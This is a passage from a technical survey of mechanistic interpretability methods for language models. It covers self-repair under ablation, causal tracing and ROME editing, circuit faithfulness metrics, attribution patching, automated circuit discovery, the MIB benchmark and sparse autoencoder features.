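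For most prompts and layers, removing a layer reduced the top answer's logit by less than the layer's direct effect. The reduction should have been at least as large, since later layers may also use the removed layer's output. On one prompt, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Late MLP layers, which often lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

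If a layer adds 1 to a logit and later layers restore 0.7 when it is missing, patching measures an effect of only 0.3. That is the correct effect of removing the layer, but it greatly understates what the layer contributes when the model runs normally. DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so this self-repair does not depend on dropout.

A small drop can occur because a later component erases less, so it does not by itself show that a backup exists. McGrath and colleagues give two examples in which an early component writes x and a later one responds to it. In the first, the later component writes −x whenever x is present, so removing the early component leaves the output at zero. In the second, the later component writes x only when x is missing, so the output stays at x. To distinguish erasure from backup, they compared the direct effect of every later layer before and after each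 removal. Attention accounted for much of the response when they removed earlier layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less.

It might seem possible to correct for self-repair by dividing every measured effect by 0.3. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, show that no fixed correction works. They removed individual heads in several models on ordinary text and defined

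self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly between heads and, for the same head, between tokens. Sometimes the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

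Some self-repair even occurred in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layers follow. The cause was the final normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the residual stream shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. If S is the original scale and S′ the new one,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

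Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so a 2% change in scale makes up for more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. This change in scale matters less for logit differences, which are usually much smaller than the logits themselves.

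The result also depends on the replacement value. When one head in Pythia-160M was ablated on the tokens where it had the largest direct effect, the scale shrank in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero ablation of another head sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though that head had been helping to predict the token.

The best protection against a misleading result is to report both direct and total effects and to record how later components change after each removal. If another component seems likely to take over for the removed one, researchers can remove both together.

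### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to decide where to change a model's knowledge. Their editing method, ROME, treats the second matrix of an MLP layer as a lookup table. It alters the matrix so that the vector representing "Space Needle" inside the layer leads the model to answer "Paris". ROME worked well, which seemed to confirm that middle MLP layers store facts.

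In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to a fact work best at the layers where that fact has a large tracing effect, as they should if tracing shows where a model stores the fact. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each one at nine layers. They measured an edit's success by how much it raised the probability of a new, false answer. They then calculated how much of the variation in success they could explain by the choice of layer, the tracing effect or both.

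| Information used | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Layer | 94.7% |
| Layer and tracing effect | 94.8% |

At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, larger tracing effects went with slightly less successful edits (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

ROME's effectiveness may be part of the explanation. Its average success was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in success on average, and adding tracing results never raised that by more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite a noisy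 subject, which closely resembles tracing.

These results refute the idea that tracing shows which layer to edit. Because edits succeed at so many layers, a successful edit is also weak evidence that the fact was stored at the edited layer. The results do not refute the tracing results themselves, because tracing measures where a model carries information when it recalls a fact, while editing tests where new information can override the old. Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several other layers contribute. They also note that tracing drew attention to the subject's last token, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens.

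The study covers short English statements of fact and models of up to 6 billion parameters, so other kinds of knowledge may behave differently. A practical way to choose where to edit is to compare edits at several layers directly.

### Faithfulness depends on the ablation

The same choices affect tests of whole circuits. Wang and colleagues reported that their circuit recovered 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference when they replaced everything outside it with averages. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with modest changes. They removed connections instead of whole heads, used values from single prompts instead of averages, and ablated components at every token position instead of only where the circuit leaves them out. The score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on the combination of changes.

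The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' hypothesis keeps specific connections at specific positions, and it gave a median score well above 100%. A score above 100% is a mismatch, because the isolated circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the full model does. Something outside the circuit must normally weaken that preference. The mismatch can be even larger in other circuits. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness scores of 3.48 and 0.07 for two circuits that process ambiguous sentences, where 1 would be a perfect match.

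A circuit's score also depends on whether the percentage is calculated before or after averaging over prompts. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives (75% + 200%) / 2, or 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues found that calculating percentages first gave substantially higher scores for the circuit Wang and colleagues had found, and that a few prompts scored tens of thousands of percent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

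More fundamentally, the choice of ablation partly determines what task the circuit has to perform. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates, at each position, what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of the transformer's connections carries only information about position, which is the same on every prompt. Resample ablation replaces this information with an identical copy from another prompt, so the connection seems unnecessary. Zero ablation deletes the information, and the program fails. The connection belongs in the circuit only if working out positions counts as part of the task.

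Miller and colleagues recommend matching the test to the claim. If a circuit is defined by connections, the test should remove connections, and if it is defined at particular token positions, the test should treat those positions separately from the others. They also recommend reporting how much the score varies between prompts.

### How much damage comes from the replacement?

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two reasons a model gets worse when researchers replace a component's output. The replacement deletes information that later components need, but it can also give them false information, such as signals that would fit a different prompt. Only the drop in performance caused by the deletion reflects the component's importance.

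To reduce the misleading part, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage:

a* = the value a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, normal output)

Here L measures how far apart the two outputs are. Gradient descent adjusts the constant, starting from the component's mean. The best constant does the least damage of any replacement that ignores the prompt. If mean ablation does more damage, the extra must come from the replacement value, because both methods delete the same information.

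On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, ablating the median component with the best constant did only 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. Most of the damage these standard methods measured therefore came from the replacement, at least for a typical component on this task.

Optimal ablation also makes Wang and colleagues' circuit look much better. With the other ablation methods, Li and Janson found circuits that had fewer connections than Wang and colleagues' circuit and outputs 84–85% closer to the full model's. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size was only 29% closer.

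They also repeated causal tracing in GPT-2 XL, replacing the subject's embeddings with a trained constant instead of adding noise. At the last token of the prompt, restoring attention layers 30–34 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, compared with a peak of 20.2% with noise. The average effect of windows centred on layers 15–23 fell from 7.0% with noise to 1.7% with the constant. Noise blurred the result here but gave the sharper peak in Zhang and Nanda's test of MLP layers, so its effect is hard to correct for afterwards.

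Optimal ablation requires researchers to train a new constant for every component and task, and the component may never produce that value on a real prompt. Because the constant is chosen to minimise the damage, the measured damage is best understood as a lower bound on how much the model loses without the component.

### Testing a whole explanation

Faithfulness tests check whether a set of components is enough to produce a behaviour, but they don't check an explanation's claims about what those components do. Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues introduced in 2022, tests the whole explanation. If the explanation is correct, some changes inside the model should make no difference. Researchers make all of those changes at once, using values from other prompts, and check whether the model still performs as well.

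Suppose someone claims that the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position where the repeated name first occurred. Then swapping their outputs between any two sentences with the same arrangement of names should not change the result, even if the names differ. When Wang and colleagues made such swaps, the logit difference dropped, so the claim would fail. A full scrub would make similar swaps for every other part of the explanation in the same run. It would also replace the outputs of heads that the explanation treats as irrelevant with values from random prompts.

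This test is stricter than patching one component at a time, because every claim of irrelevance has to hold at once. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied the same idea to induction heads in a small model. Larger models often have too many paths to treat separately, so Miller and colleagues left such tests out of their experiments.

Researchers also need to consider how much an explanation rules out, because one that rules out very little can still score well. For example, an explanation that treats no two prompts as interchangeable allows no swaps, so it cannot fail.

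### Controls in recent studies

Some studies from 2026 include checks against these problems. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) investigates how models pick up a pattern from examples. Each example has three tokens, with the third repeating the first, and the model has to complete a new sequence. With one example, Gemma 2-2B was right 17% of the time. Copying in the outputs of selected heads from a prompt with ten examples raised this to 88%.

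As a control, Wessel patched the same number of random heads from outside the circuit. This lowered accuracy to 9%, so the gain was specific to the selected heads. Wessel also patched in values from prompts that followed the same rule but shared no tokens with the target. Patching the group of heads that seemed to carry the rule then raised accuracy to 54%, compared with 71% when the prompts shared tokens. Most of the gain therefore came from information about the rule, and the rest depended on particular tokens. In Llama 3.1-8B, patching random heads raised accuracy from 60% to 67%. Without the random-head control, a gain of a few points might have been mistaken for evidence of a circuit.

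Thavarasa and Sukumar used mismatched prompts to separate whether the number is greater than 5 from whether the answer is "dog", since the two usually go together. They swapped the rule so that numbers above 5 led to "cat", then patched from these prompts into ordinary ones. If the model still answered "dog", the patched layer carried the result of the comparison, and if it answered "cat", the layer carried the word. In Gemma-3-4B, the result of the comparison determined the answer at layer 22, and the word determined it at layer 23.

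They also patched along a random direction of the same length as the one they had found for the comparison. Patching along the learned direction moved the logit difference 67% of the way to its value in the other prompt, while the random direction moved it only 3%, so not just any change of that size would have worked.

The researchers fixed their thresholds before running the main experiments, which covered three models in six languages. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the results met their criteria for a separate step that tests the condition. The exception was Qwen3-8B in Tamil, where one measure was 0.57, below the threshold of 0.6. They attribute this to their rule for choosing the layer, and the model passes at a different layer, but they still report it as a failure. If they had chosen the layer or threshold afterwards, readers could not have known about the near miss.

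Testing many locations can also mislead, because some will show an effect by chance. *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) patched internal states between versions of a question that differed in the score penalty for consulting an expert. It adjusted the effects for controls and corrected for the number of comparisons. It counted an effect only if patching in both directions moved the model's decision as predicted, and 18 of the 36 comparisons met this standard. The wording of the penalty had a reproducible effect in all three models at the position where the model responds, but not at the position of the number that states the penalty.

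## How were the methods made fast enough for large models?

Activation patching needs a separate run for each component at each token position, for every pair of prompts. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads, so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 runs for a single pair of prompts. For neurons, *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) counts 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for a 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model. Patching the connections between components adds more runs, because a component can send its output to every later one. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts 32,000 connections even in GPT-2 small.

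### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Researchers can save runs by using logit attribution to decide what to patch. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, did this in Chinchilla 70B, which has 80 layers of 64 heads. They studied exam-style multiple-choice questions with options labelled A to D. Chinchilla 7B picked the right letter 26% of the time, about chance level, while the 70B model was right 68% of the time. The researchers wanted to know how the larger model gets from the content of the correct option to its letter.

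A single run per prompt gave the direct effects of all 5,120 attention heads and 80 MLP layers. On average over 128 prompts, 32 heads and 13 MLP layers accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect, which left only 45 components to patch. Copying the outputs of all 45 from a run on one question into a run on another recovered most of the model's accuracy on the first question.

Patching the components one at a time gave less tidy results. The two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and the researchers had no satisfying explanation. Head 24.18 had a larger total effect than direct effect, because it mainly passes information about which option is correct to later heads. It reached the patching stage only because it also had some direct effect.

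The researchers then sorted the heads by their attention patterns. The "correct letter" heads attend from the final token to the letter of the correct option and raise that letter's logit. Other heads attend about equally to all four letters, or mostly to the same letter whatever the answer.

The queries and keys of the correct letter heads could be compressed to three dimensions without hurting performance. These dimensions seemed to represent an item's place in a list, such as "third item", but the representation was partly specific to the usual labels. When random capital letters replaced A to D, the compressed heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss, whereas a representation of position alone should work equally well with any labels.

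Lieberum and colleagues showed that the methods work on a model of this size. But they closely examined only the last part of the circuit, found the results noisy and sometimes contradictory, and called for automation because the manual work was laborious.

### Attribution patching

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, replaces the separate patched runs with an estimate from calculus. Let M be the metric, such as the logit difference, a the activation in the run that receives the patch, and a′ the value to patch in. The gradient ∇M(a) gives the rate at which M changes as each entry of a changes. For a small patch,

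M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a)

In denoising, a is the corrupted value and a′ is the clean one, so the gradient comes from the corrupted run. If a patch would change a head's output by (0.5, −0.2) and the gradient is (3, 1), the estimated effect is 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3.

The method is fast because backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training, yields the gradient for every activation at once. A researcher runs the model forward on both prompts and backward on one of them, then estimates the effect of every patch with a multiplication and a sum. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the whole procedure is equivalent to about four runs. The GPT-2 XL example would otherwise take 120,000 runs, which is 30,000 times as many. Nanda admits that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch whole layers first and split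 up only the important ones.

Unlike logit attribution, attribution patching estimates total effects, because the gradient also passes through later components. The estimate for an attention layer is the sum of the estimates for its heads, but adding estimates for heads in different layers can count the same effect twice.

Nanda compared the estimates with real patching on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. The estimates were good for head outputs, queries, keys, values and attention patterns, and they recovered the broad outline of the circuit. They were bad for the whole residual stream and the first MLP layer. A linear approximation suits small changes, and replacing the whole residual stream is a large change. The first MLP layer seems to act as an extension of the embedding, so patching it is more like replacing one word with another than slightly changing a value.

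Nanda recommends using attribution patching to generate hypotheses, then testing the top-ranked components with activation patching. A false positive then wastes one run, but a false negative may never be discovered because low-ranked components aren't tested.

### When the gradient misleads

False negatives are easy to construct. If the metric is M(a) = max(0, a − 1), patching a from 0 to 3 has a true effect of 2, but the gradient at a = 0 is 0, so the estimated effect is also 0. Patching from 3 to 0 gives an estimate of −3, while the true effect is −2.

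Integrated gradients is a method that averages the gradient along the straight path between the two values:

estimate = (a′ − a) · average of ∇M along the path

In the example, the gradient is 0 for the first third of the path and 1 for the rest, so the average is 2/3 and the estimate is 3 × 2/3 = 2, which is correct. In practice, researchers average over a limited number of points. Five evenly spaced points (0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7) would give 1.8.

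Each point needs another forward and backward pass, and giving every component its own path multiplies the number of passes by the number of components. A faster version moves the token embeddings from one prompt to the other in steps and records the gradients throughout the model at each step. All components then share the same passes, but the result is no longer exact for any one component because the rest of the model also changes at each step.

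Kramár and colleagues looked for the most important false negatives in transformers and found that many came from saturated attention. When a head puts nearly all its attention on one token, a small change to the query or key has almost no effect, but a large change might shift the attention to another token. Suppose a head splits its attention between two tokens, and the first has an attention score 8 higher than the second. Softmax gives the first token a weight of 0.9997. A patch that makes the scores equal would lower this weight to 0.5, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003.

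The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the softmax with the patched query or key and multiplies the exact change in attention weights by the metric's gradient with respect to those weights. If the metric rises by 4 for each unit of attention on the first token, the estimated effect in the example changes from about −0.01 to −2. Doing this for every query and key takes less computation than two forward passes.

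Other false negatives came from direct and indirect effects that nearly cancel. If a component has a direct effect of 1.0 and an indirect effect of −0.9, its total effect is 0.1, and overestimating the size of the indirect effect by 11% would bring the estimate down to about zero. AtP* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. When the blocked layer is the one that carries the indirect effect, that effect no longer cancels the direct one. One backward pass per layer is still far fewer than one per neuron.

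Kramár and colleagues tested several fast methods on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. Plain attribution patching needed less compute to find the important components than the other methods they tried, and AtP* improved on it. On one set of prompts in the largest model, most of the improvement for attention came from the softmax correction. The researchers also suggest patching random subsets of the low-ranked components together to put a statistical limit on the size of any missed effect.

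The softmax correction handles only the first nonlinear step after a patched query or key. In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) traced most of the remaining error to the rest of the network. The metric's curvature (how quickly its gradient changes) was 2 to 66 times the value predicted from the patched component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting only for the component's own curvature gave errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

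They instead add the second-order term from calculus:

corrected estimate = δ · ∇M(a) + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the activation. If M(a) = a² and a goes from 1 to 3, the ordinary estimate is 4 and the second term adds 4, giving the exact change of 8. The size of the second term divided by the size of the first also indicates how large the ordinary estimate's error may be. In this example the ratio is 1, so the error may be as large as the estimate itself.

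The correction requires a second backward pass, so Zhang and Wang propose screening all components with the ordinary estimate and correcting only those with a high warning score. For large patches, they split the path into several steps and correct each one. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, where they estimate that integrated gradients takes about 25 GPU-days per task. The theory assumes smooth functions, and the correction would fail on max(0, a − 1) at a = 0, where the first and second derivatives are both zero. This restriction is fairly minor for current language models, which mostly use smooth activation functions.

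### Automated circuit discovery

Fast estimates rank components, but a circuit also includes connections. Conmy and colleagues automated the search for them with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It starts from the whole model and works backwards from the output:

1. Take one connection into the current component and replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt.
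2. Measure how much further the output distribution has moved from the full model's, using KL divergence.
3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the connection corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. After testing every connection into this component, move to the next one back.

The connections that survive form the circuit. A higher threshold gives a smaller one.

ACDC removes connections one at a time, so the circuit it finds can depend on the order. In an OR circuit, where either of two connections is enough, it discards whichever it tests first and keeps the other, so the result doesn't show the redundancy.

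ACDC's best-known result is on the Greater-Than task, where GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 connections. Researchers had already found all 68 by hand, and these connections included all five types of component in the published circuit. On the indirect-object task, every head that one run recovered belongs to Wang and colleagues' circuit. However, ACDC missed the negative name movers when its metric was logit difference, and with KL divergence it found them only at very low thresholds.

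In a broader test, Conmy and colleagues treated published circuits as correct. They counted how many of the circuits' connections each method found, and how many others it wrongly included, at a range of thresholds. ACDC did better overall than two older pruning methods, but its results were sensitive to the settings. On two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, it did poorly when it patched in values from corrupted prompts but recovered the circuits perfectly when it patched in zeros.

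ACDC still needs a run for every connection it tests. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoid this with edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies the gradient estimate to connections. A component's input is a sum of earlier outputs, so for a connection from a sender to a receiver,

score = (sender's corrupted output − sender's clean output) · gradient of M with respect to the receiver's input

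EAP takes the gradient from the clean run. It scores all connections with two forward passes and one backward pass, averages the scores over prompts, and keeps the connections with the largest absolute scores.

EAP cannot use KL divergence from the clean output as its metric. That divergence is at its minimum of zero in the clean run, so every gradient there is zero and every connection would score 0. Syed and colleagues instead used task-specific metrics such as logit difference.

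EAP matched the published circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks, even though its scores were only loosely related to the real patching effects. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the scores explained 27% of the variation in the real effects, and the worst outliers were large overestimates. A rough ranking may be enough to separate a few important connections from thousands of irrelevant ones. Syed and colleagues recommend running EAP first and then ACDC on what remains, which worked better than EAP alone in the same small model.

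### Hand-found circuits as the standard of truth

All of these comparisons assume that the published circuits are right. Conmy and colleagues doubt this, since researchers working by hand have probably included unnecessary connections and missed important ones. The published indirect-object circuit has 1,041 connections, and the researchers who found it listed gaps in their understanding. If an algorithm finds a real connection that they missed, the comparison counts it as an error. Nor can these comparisons measure how well a method works on behaviours that nobody has yet explained, where automation would be most useful.

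Researchers still score new methods against the circuits found by hand. *IBCircuit* (2026) does this with a method that learns which components to keep. The method does better than the alternatives on the indirect-object task but worse than ACDC on Greater-Than.

*CircuitKIT* (2026) reports faithfulness and overlap with the known circuit separately. It tests six algorithms on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, selecting whole components and setting everything outside the circuit to zero. Five of the algorithms appear below.

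| Algorithm | Faithfulness | Known heads found | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.883 | 60% | 66 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.698 | 60% | 87 |
| IBCircuit | 0.709 | 33% | 63 |
| ACDC | 0.039 | 13% | 3,322 |
| CDT | 1.000 | 0% | 25 |

CDT, the fastest of them, got a perfect faithfulness score without any of the known heads. Either GPT-2 small can do the task in more than one way or this test of faithfulness is too lenient, but we can't tell which from these results. ACDC did poorly partly because it selects connections, while this experiment scored whole components.

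### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, evaluates methods mostly without using circuits found by hand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and the results of a public competition based on it. One of the benchmark's two tracks tests methods for finding circuits, and the other tests methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the position of the correct option.

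Both tracks use four tasks: identifying indirect objects, adding and subtracting numbers of up to two digits, answering multiple-choice questions whose answers are in the prompt, and answering school science questions from the easy and challenging sets of the ARC dataset. The second track adds RAVEL, a task about the attributes of cities. The language models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested only on tasks where it is at least 75% accurate. Researchers trained a fifth model, from the InterpBench collection, to contain a specific circuit, so its correct circuit is known.

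For the circuit track, a method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model's connections. The benchmark replaces everything outside each circuit with values from a corrupted prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

where each term is a logit difference. It then summarises the nine results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average faithfulness across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance of faithfulness from 1, and lower is better. A method whose circuits all have a faithfulness of 2 would get an impressive CPR of 2 but a poor CMD of 1, because its circuits favour the right answer twice as strongly as the model does.

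The table gives the scores for EAP and for EAP with integrated gradients along the input embeddings (EAP-IG), with randomly chosen circuits for comparison.

| Task and model | CMD, random | CMD, EAP | CMD, EAP-IG | CPR, EAP | CPR, EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 | 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.20 | 1.85 |
| Indirect object, Qwen | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 1.63 |
| Indirect object, Gemma | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 1.29 | 3.20 |
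| Indirect object, Llama | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.85 | 2.08 |
| Arithmetic, Llama | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 1.16 |
| Multiple choice, Gemma | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 1.49 | 1.64 |
| Multiple choice, Llama | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| Science (easy), Gemma | 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.08 | 1.53 |
| Science (easy), Llama | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
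| Science (challenge), Llama | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.82 | 0.98 |

Both methods do far better than chance. Integrated gradients raises CPR in every row, but its effect on CMD is mixed. On the InterpBench model, where higher scores are better, random circuits scored 0.44. The best method shown, a version of EAP that applies integrated gradients to activations, scored 0.81.

The two scores for EAP-IG must come from different circuits, because an average faithfulness of 3.20 would make CMD at least 2.20, not 0.04. Presumably the CPR circuits keep the connections that most favour the right answer, while the CMD circuits also keep those that oppose it. CMD is therefore closer to what most people mean by explaining a behaviour. But both scores average over circuit size on a linear scale, so circuits with under 10% of the connections make up only a tenth of the range, and a method can do well on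 CMD without finding a small circuit.

Exact patching of every connection took too much compute for most of the benchmark, and it did not always score best where it was scored. On the indirect-object task, its CPR was 2.30 in GPT-2, higher than EAP-IG's, but 1.21 in Qwen, lower than EAP-IG's 1.63. Connections interact, so knowing the exact effect of each one on its own does not guarantee a good set.

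Three teams entered eight methods in the competition's circuit track. Nikankin and colleagues got especially strong CMD scores by improving how connections are chosen after EAP-IG has scored them. They resampled the training prompts, dropped connections whose scores changed sign, and reserved a share of the circuit for the most helpful connections. Mondorf and colleagues got the strongest CPR scores by averaging three versions of EAP with a slower method that learns which connections to prune. This raised CPR in GPT-2 from 1.85 to 2.43, but they tested it only on the two smallest models.

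CMD improved only slightly where it was already low, for example from 0.03 to 0.02 in GPT-2. The gains were also uneven. On multiple choice in Llama, Nikankin and colleagues' method had a CMD of 0.45, much worse than plain EAP's 0.09. A third entry, from Brunello and colleagues, scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD on the indirect-object task was 0.02 in GPT-2 but 0.57 in Qwen.

Distributed alignment search, a supervised method that learns directions in activation space, originally performed best on the track for variables. SAE features did no better than single neurons. The only team that entered this track improved the results with nonlinear projections.

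### Results from 2026

Several newer papers have used MIB's scores to test their methods. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) tested RelP, which changes the rules for passing credit back through nonlinear steps. Compared with the methods in the original benchmark, RelP had the best CMD on three tasks in Llama-3.1 and the second-best on the other two. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) reports that a method based on the geometry of answer tokens scores comparably to EAP and EAP-IG.

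How accurate a circuit appears depends partly on what the test counts as part of it. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested a core of connections that ACDC selected across different kinds of input. Accuracy was between 0.12 and 0.62, depending on the model, when the test kept only those connections, and between 0.51 and 0.99 when it kept every outgoing connection of any component with at least one selected connection. The difference was 0.85 in Pythia-1.4B, so most of that circuit's apparent accuracy came from connections that ACDC had not selected.

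*Slaying the Hydra* (2026) addresses interactions between components with a method called JuntaLearner, and compares it with a rival, MAttr, on twelve combinations of model and task from MIB. MAttr had the higher CPR, but mostly because its circuits overshot the full model's performance. JuntaLearner did better on CMD, where lower is better, averaging about 0.24 against MAttr's 0.92. Its circuits were also more faithful than circuits built by ranking components by the exact effect of patching each one individually.

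## How are the methods applied to sparse autoencoder features?

The circuits described so far consist mostly of attention heads, MLP layers and neurons, because these parts are built into the architecture. Many of these parts do several unrelated jobs. Kissane and colleagues examined all 144 heads of GPT-2 small and found only 14 that might do only one job, which suggests that about 90% do at least two. Head 10.2, a backup name mover in the indirect-object circuit, also copies digits in text such as "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8" and helps predict the random-looking characters at the end of web links. Removing it hurt performance on both of these tasks more than removing any other head in its layer.

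A likely cause is superposition. A model that represents more concepts than it has neurons can spread each concept over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many concepts. Patching one neuron then slightly changes the representations of all those concepts, and the effect on one set of prompts is weak evidence of the neuron's role on others.

### Encoder, decoder and error

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each entry in the dictionary is a feature, and there are usually many more features than the activation has dimensions. For an activation a, the encoder computes how strongly each feature is present, and the decoder adds up the corresponding vectors:

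f = ReLU(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)

â = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, W_enc is a learned matrix, and b_enc and b_dec are learned constants. The vectors d₁ to dₘ, each of length 1, are the features' directions. The reconstruction â is never perfect, so the full decomposition has an error term:

a = â + ε

Training minimises the squared length of ε plus a penalty proportional to f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ. The penalty drives most strengths to zero, often leaving a few dozen active features. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance, so they label the features afterwards, mainly by reading the passages on which each one is most active.

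In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs for a 70-million-parameter model, and the reconstruction error made up 1–15% of the variance in the activations. If researchers replaced a with â, they would change the model's output before patching anything.

Suppose the activation is (2.5, 1.7) and one feature is active, with direction (0.8, 0.6) and strength 3. With no constant terms, the reconstruction is (2.4, 1.8) and the error is (0.1, −0.1). If the answer direction is (2, −1), the activation contributes 3.3 to the logit difference, of which 3.0 comes from the feature and 0.3 from the error. Setting the feature to zero while keeping the error lowers the contribution by 3.0, which is the feature's own share. Dropping the error as well lowers it by 3.3, which wrongly attributes to the feature the 0.3 that the SAE failed to capture.

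To patch one feature, researchers therefore change only its strength and leave everything else in place, including the error:

patched activation = a + (new strength − old strength) × d

Researchers can also treat the autoencoder's reconstruction error as a component and patch it separately. This measures how much a behaviour depends on the part of the activation that the features don't capture.

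### Which words a feature promotes

Logit attribution works on features without modification. Leaving normalisation aside, a feature with strength f and direction d adds

f × (d · u)

to the logit of a token whose unembedding vector is u. Only f depends on the prompt. Multiplying d by the whole unembedding matrix and sorting the results therefore lists the tokens that the feature promotes whenever it is active. Kissane and colleagues credit this use of direct effects on the logits to *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken and colleagues, 2023), which also supplied the basic SAE design they used.

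One of their features, from a two-layer model, is active when a token appears for the second time and "board" followed it the first time, as in "blackboard … black". The feature promotes "board" more than any other token. To check this interpretation, they searched a million tokens of text for places that fit the pattern but where the feature was inactive. They found 68, and in all of them "board" was an unlikely next word, often because the text contained a stronger pattern to continue.

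Because the list covers only direct effects, it is most useful for features in late layers.

Logit attribution can also explain why a feature is active, with the feature's encoder vector in place of the answer direction. Before the ReLU, a feature's strength is the dot product of its encoder vector and the activation. If the activation is a layer's attention output, the dot product splits into one part per head, and each head's part splits further by source token.

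Kissane and colleagues used SAE features to investigate why GPT-2 small has several induction heads that seem to do the same job. The features most closely tied to head 5.1 responded to repeated text only when at least two tokens matched, as in "ABC … AB", while those tied to head 5.5 needed only one. The researchers then tested this without the SAE by replacing the "A" before the second "B" with a random token. Head 5.1's average attention to "C" fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5.5's was still 0.43.

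They found the role of "and" in the indirect-object circuit in a similar way, by setting the features of layer 5's attention output to zero one at a time while keeping the autoencoder's reconstruction error. They formed a hypothesis from these features and confirmed it with ordinary patching. Wang and colleagues had patched the right heads but could not tell what information these heads passed on.

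### Sparse feature circuits

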